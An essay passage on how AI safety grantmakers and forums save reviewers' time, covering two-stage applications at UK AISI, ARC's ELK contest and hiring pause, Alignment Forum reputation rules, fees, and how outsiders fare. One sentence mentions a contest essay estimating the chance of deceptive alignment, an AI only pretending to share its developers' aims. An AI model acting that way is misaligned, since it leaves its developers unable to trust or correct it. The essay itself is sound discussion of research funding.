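Not everyone agrees that the field needs more grantmakers. In an online discussion, one commenter extrapolated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers, which doesn't look like a shortage. Another suggested that some grantmakers should perhaps do direct work instead. Others replied that the count should include everyone who could work in the field if somebody paid them. The value of information about a person is central to this disagreement. An extra grantmaker who can identify good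 people is worth a lot if many of them are waiting for money, but would mostly read weak proposals if most of them already have funding.

A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts newcomers most. Suppose any proposal takes ten hours to evaluate properly, and a grantmaker can spend those hours on either a $3 million grant to an organisation or a $30,000 grant to a newcomer. The newcomer's project would have to achieve 100 times as much per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time. A busy funder therefore has a reason to ignore small applications, even if it believes many of them are good, unless it can evaluate them much faster.

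### Asking for less at first

Funders can evaluate applications faster by asking only the most promising applicants for a full proposal. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this in the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research with money from governments, companies and charities. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects.

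Suppose that judging a first application takes 20 minutes and judging a full one takes three hours. Judging 800 applicants in two stages then takes about 570 hours, while judging full applications from all of them would take 2,400. If a full application takes 20 extra hours to write, the 700 or so applicants who stopped at the first stage saved about 14,000 hours in total.

Giving feedback to unsuccessful applicants would use up some of the time saved. Fifteen minutes for each of about 740 people adds 185 hours, roughly a third of the reading time, so funders have a strong incentive to say nothing. But applicants who don't know why they failed may send the same proposal to the next funder or ask a senior researcher what was wrong with it, which shifts part of the work to someone else.

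ARC tried a compromise during its contest. Anyone could email a rough outline, and ARC would try to send back a stock reply saying, for example, that the idea qualified, was hard to understand or was unlikely to be on track. ARC warned that it might run out of time even for this.

*What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes a more radical change, judging the project and the applicant separately. A funder that waits for proposals normally needs each applicant to both have a good idea and be the right person to carry it out. The Launch Sequence, an open call from the Institute for Progress, lets people submit an idea without expecting to do the work, which helps those with good ideas but no track record. This approach doesn't obviously save senior time, because someone still has to find a person to run each project, and the post describes grantmakers as very busy.

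### Reputation on the Alignment Forum

A forum can save its readers time by restricting who may post, without judging each post in advance. According to Transformer, authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. They can earn it by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong, but a job in alignment is not enough.

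The rule leaves much of the sorting to LessWrong's readers. If hundreds of people each look at a few newcomers' posts, they may find the good ones without any senior researcher reading all of them. The senior time saved depends on who reads the posts first. Many senior people read LessWrong too, and a newcomer needs existing members' attention to gain their trust.

The rule probably works better against machine-written text than a check on individual posts would. A language model can produce good prose in minutes, so a moderator who judges posts by their prose is in the same position as the editor in Achim's model. A year of posts and replies to objections is harder to fake, though a persistent user with a good model might manage it.

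A forum could also ban machine-written text. That would save time only if moderators could recognise the text quickly, and it would be hardest on people who use a model to correct their English. The dispute over the ELK entry suggests also testing whether authors can explain their idea when questioned. But a senior researcher would probably have to ask the questions, so the forum would want to use this test only on posts that had passed a quicker one.

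### What the rules save and whom they exclude

| Rule | Example | How it saves time | Who is likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with known objections | ARC's contest | Readers check entries against a published list | People who reject the organiser's view of the problem |
| Send a short application first | UK AISI | Most proposals get only a quick reading | People whose ideas take long to explain |
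| Earn a reputation | The Alignment Forum | Members read work by people they already trust | Newcomers, and academics who don't use LessWrong |
| Close to submissions | ARC's 2024 hiring | Nobody reads anything for months | People who can't wait |
| Pay a fee | Hypothetical | Some people don't submit | People with little money |

A length limit is easy to apply, but it favours familiar ideas. Someone who proposes a variation on a well-known method can describe it in a paragraph, because the reader knows the rest. An unfamiliar approach may need two pages before it makes sense. ARC's list of objections has less of this problem because entrants could write as much as they needed, though they first had to read a long technical report.

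Closing to submissions saves the most time while it lasts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of the year, according to its *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. People could still express interest, but ARC didn't plan to process anything until then. If everyone waits, the same reading happens later, perhaps in larger and more efficient batches. The reading is avoided only when people give up, and the best candidates may give up first because they have other offers.

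A flat fee of $50 on each of the 197 ELK entries would have raised only $9,850, enough for about 14 hours at the mentors' rate. The fee would mainly discourage people from entering, and it would discourage a poor student with a good idea more than a wealthy amateur with a bad one. The organiser could refund the fee for any entry that a reader found worthwhile, which would favour people who were confident in their work. But overconfident people would still pay, and they may be the people it is most important to discourage.

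The reputation rule is the hardest to defend as fair, because it excludes some people with plenty of relevant experience who built their reputation elsewhere. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, is quoted in Transformer as writing that some established academics think LessWrong's users are at the peak of "mount stupid", meaning very confident and very ignorant. Academics who believe that are unlikely to spend months posting there to get into the Alignment Forum, so the forum loses critics who know the existing literature.

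### Good submissions from outsiders

Transformer's broader objection to this sort of gatekeeping is that ideas get too little scrutiny and research gathers around a few topics when a small community relies on people it knows. But Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger's application means "now I have to vet you", while someone he already knows is much easier. Altair can avoid hours of checking by choosing an acquaintance, but good strangers then have to meet a higher standard.

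Some outsiders have got through. One entrant in the third round of the earlier alignment prize developed an idea about AI safety in their spare time while doing coursework and research on computational molecule design. The Coefficient Giving post reports that much of the funder's success in getting large new organisations started has come from finding founders outside its immediate networks. That counts against relying on acquaintances, but the funder went looking for those founders, which takes grantmakers' time, so it doesn't show that an open inbox would have worked as well.

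Karnofsky's own entry to the ELK contest is harder to classify. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have given him $15,000 if he had not been on its board. By his own account, he has next to no formal technical education, so the judges evidently didn't require credentials. But he had talked about AI at length with Paul Christiano, who led ARC and designed the contest, and few outsiders have that opportunity.

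A contest open to anyone can still favor some ideas over others. ARC told entrants that it doubted anyone could solve ELK just by collecting better data, and that it would hold such proposals to a higher bar. If ARC was right, this saved people from working on something hopeless, but if it was wrong, the rule made it less likely to find out. One commenter on the results also argued that the contest's basic requirement, a method that works in the worst case, excluded the most promising directions.

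Another contest rewarded disagreement with the funder. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its views on AI and received 135, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. A first prize of $50,000 went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. A second prize of $37,500 went to one that put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' aims, below 1% by default. So a funder can recognise a good argument against its own position, at least when it has asked for one. It might be less generous to the same argument in an ordinary grant application, where it has to decide whether to fund years of work based on it.

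These cases can't show how many good outsiders the rules stop, because people usually hear only about those who succeeded. ARC provided a partial check by encouraging all entrants to publish their proposals, so that anyone could look for good ideas it had missed. Funders could also publish rejected applications if the applicants agreed, and this would take senior researchers' time only if they chose to read them.

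Publishing doesn't help with ideas that nobody submits. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience commented on Karnofsky's essay that they had thought of two strategies after two hours of reading. They didn't enter because they suspected they had misunderstood the problem and didn't want to waste the ARC team's time. They may well have been right that the strategies weren't worth submitting, since most entrants had ideas that ARC already knew. But the contest was partly meant to find people, and considerate people are more likely than overconfident ones to exclude themselves. The engineer could have emailed a short outline and, if ARC had time, received a one-line answer.
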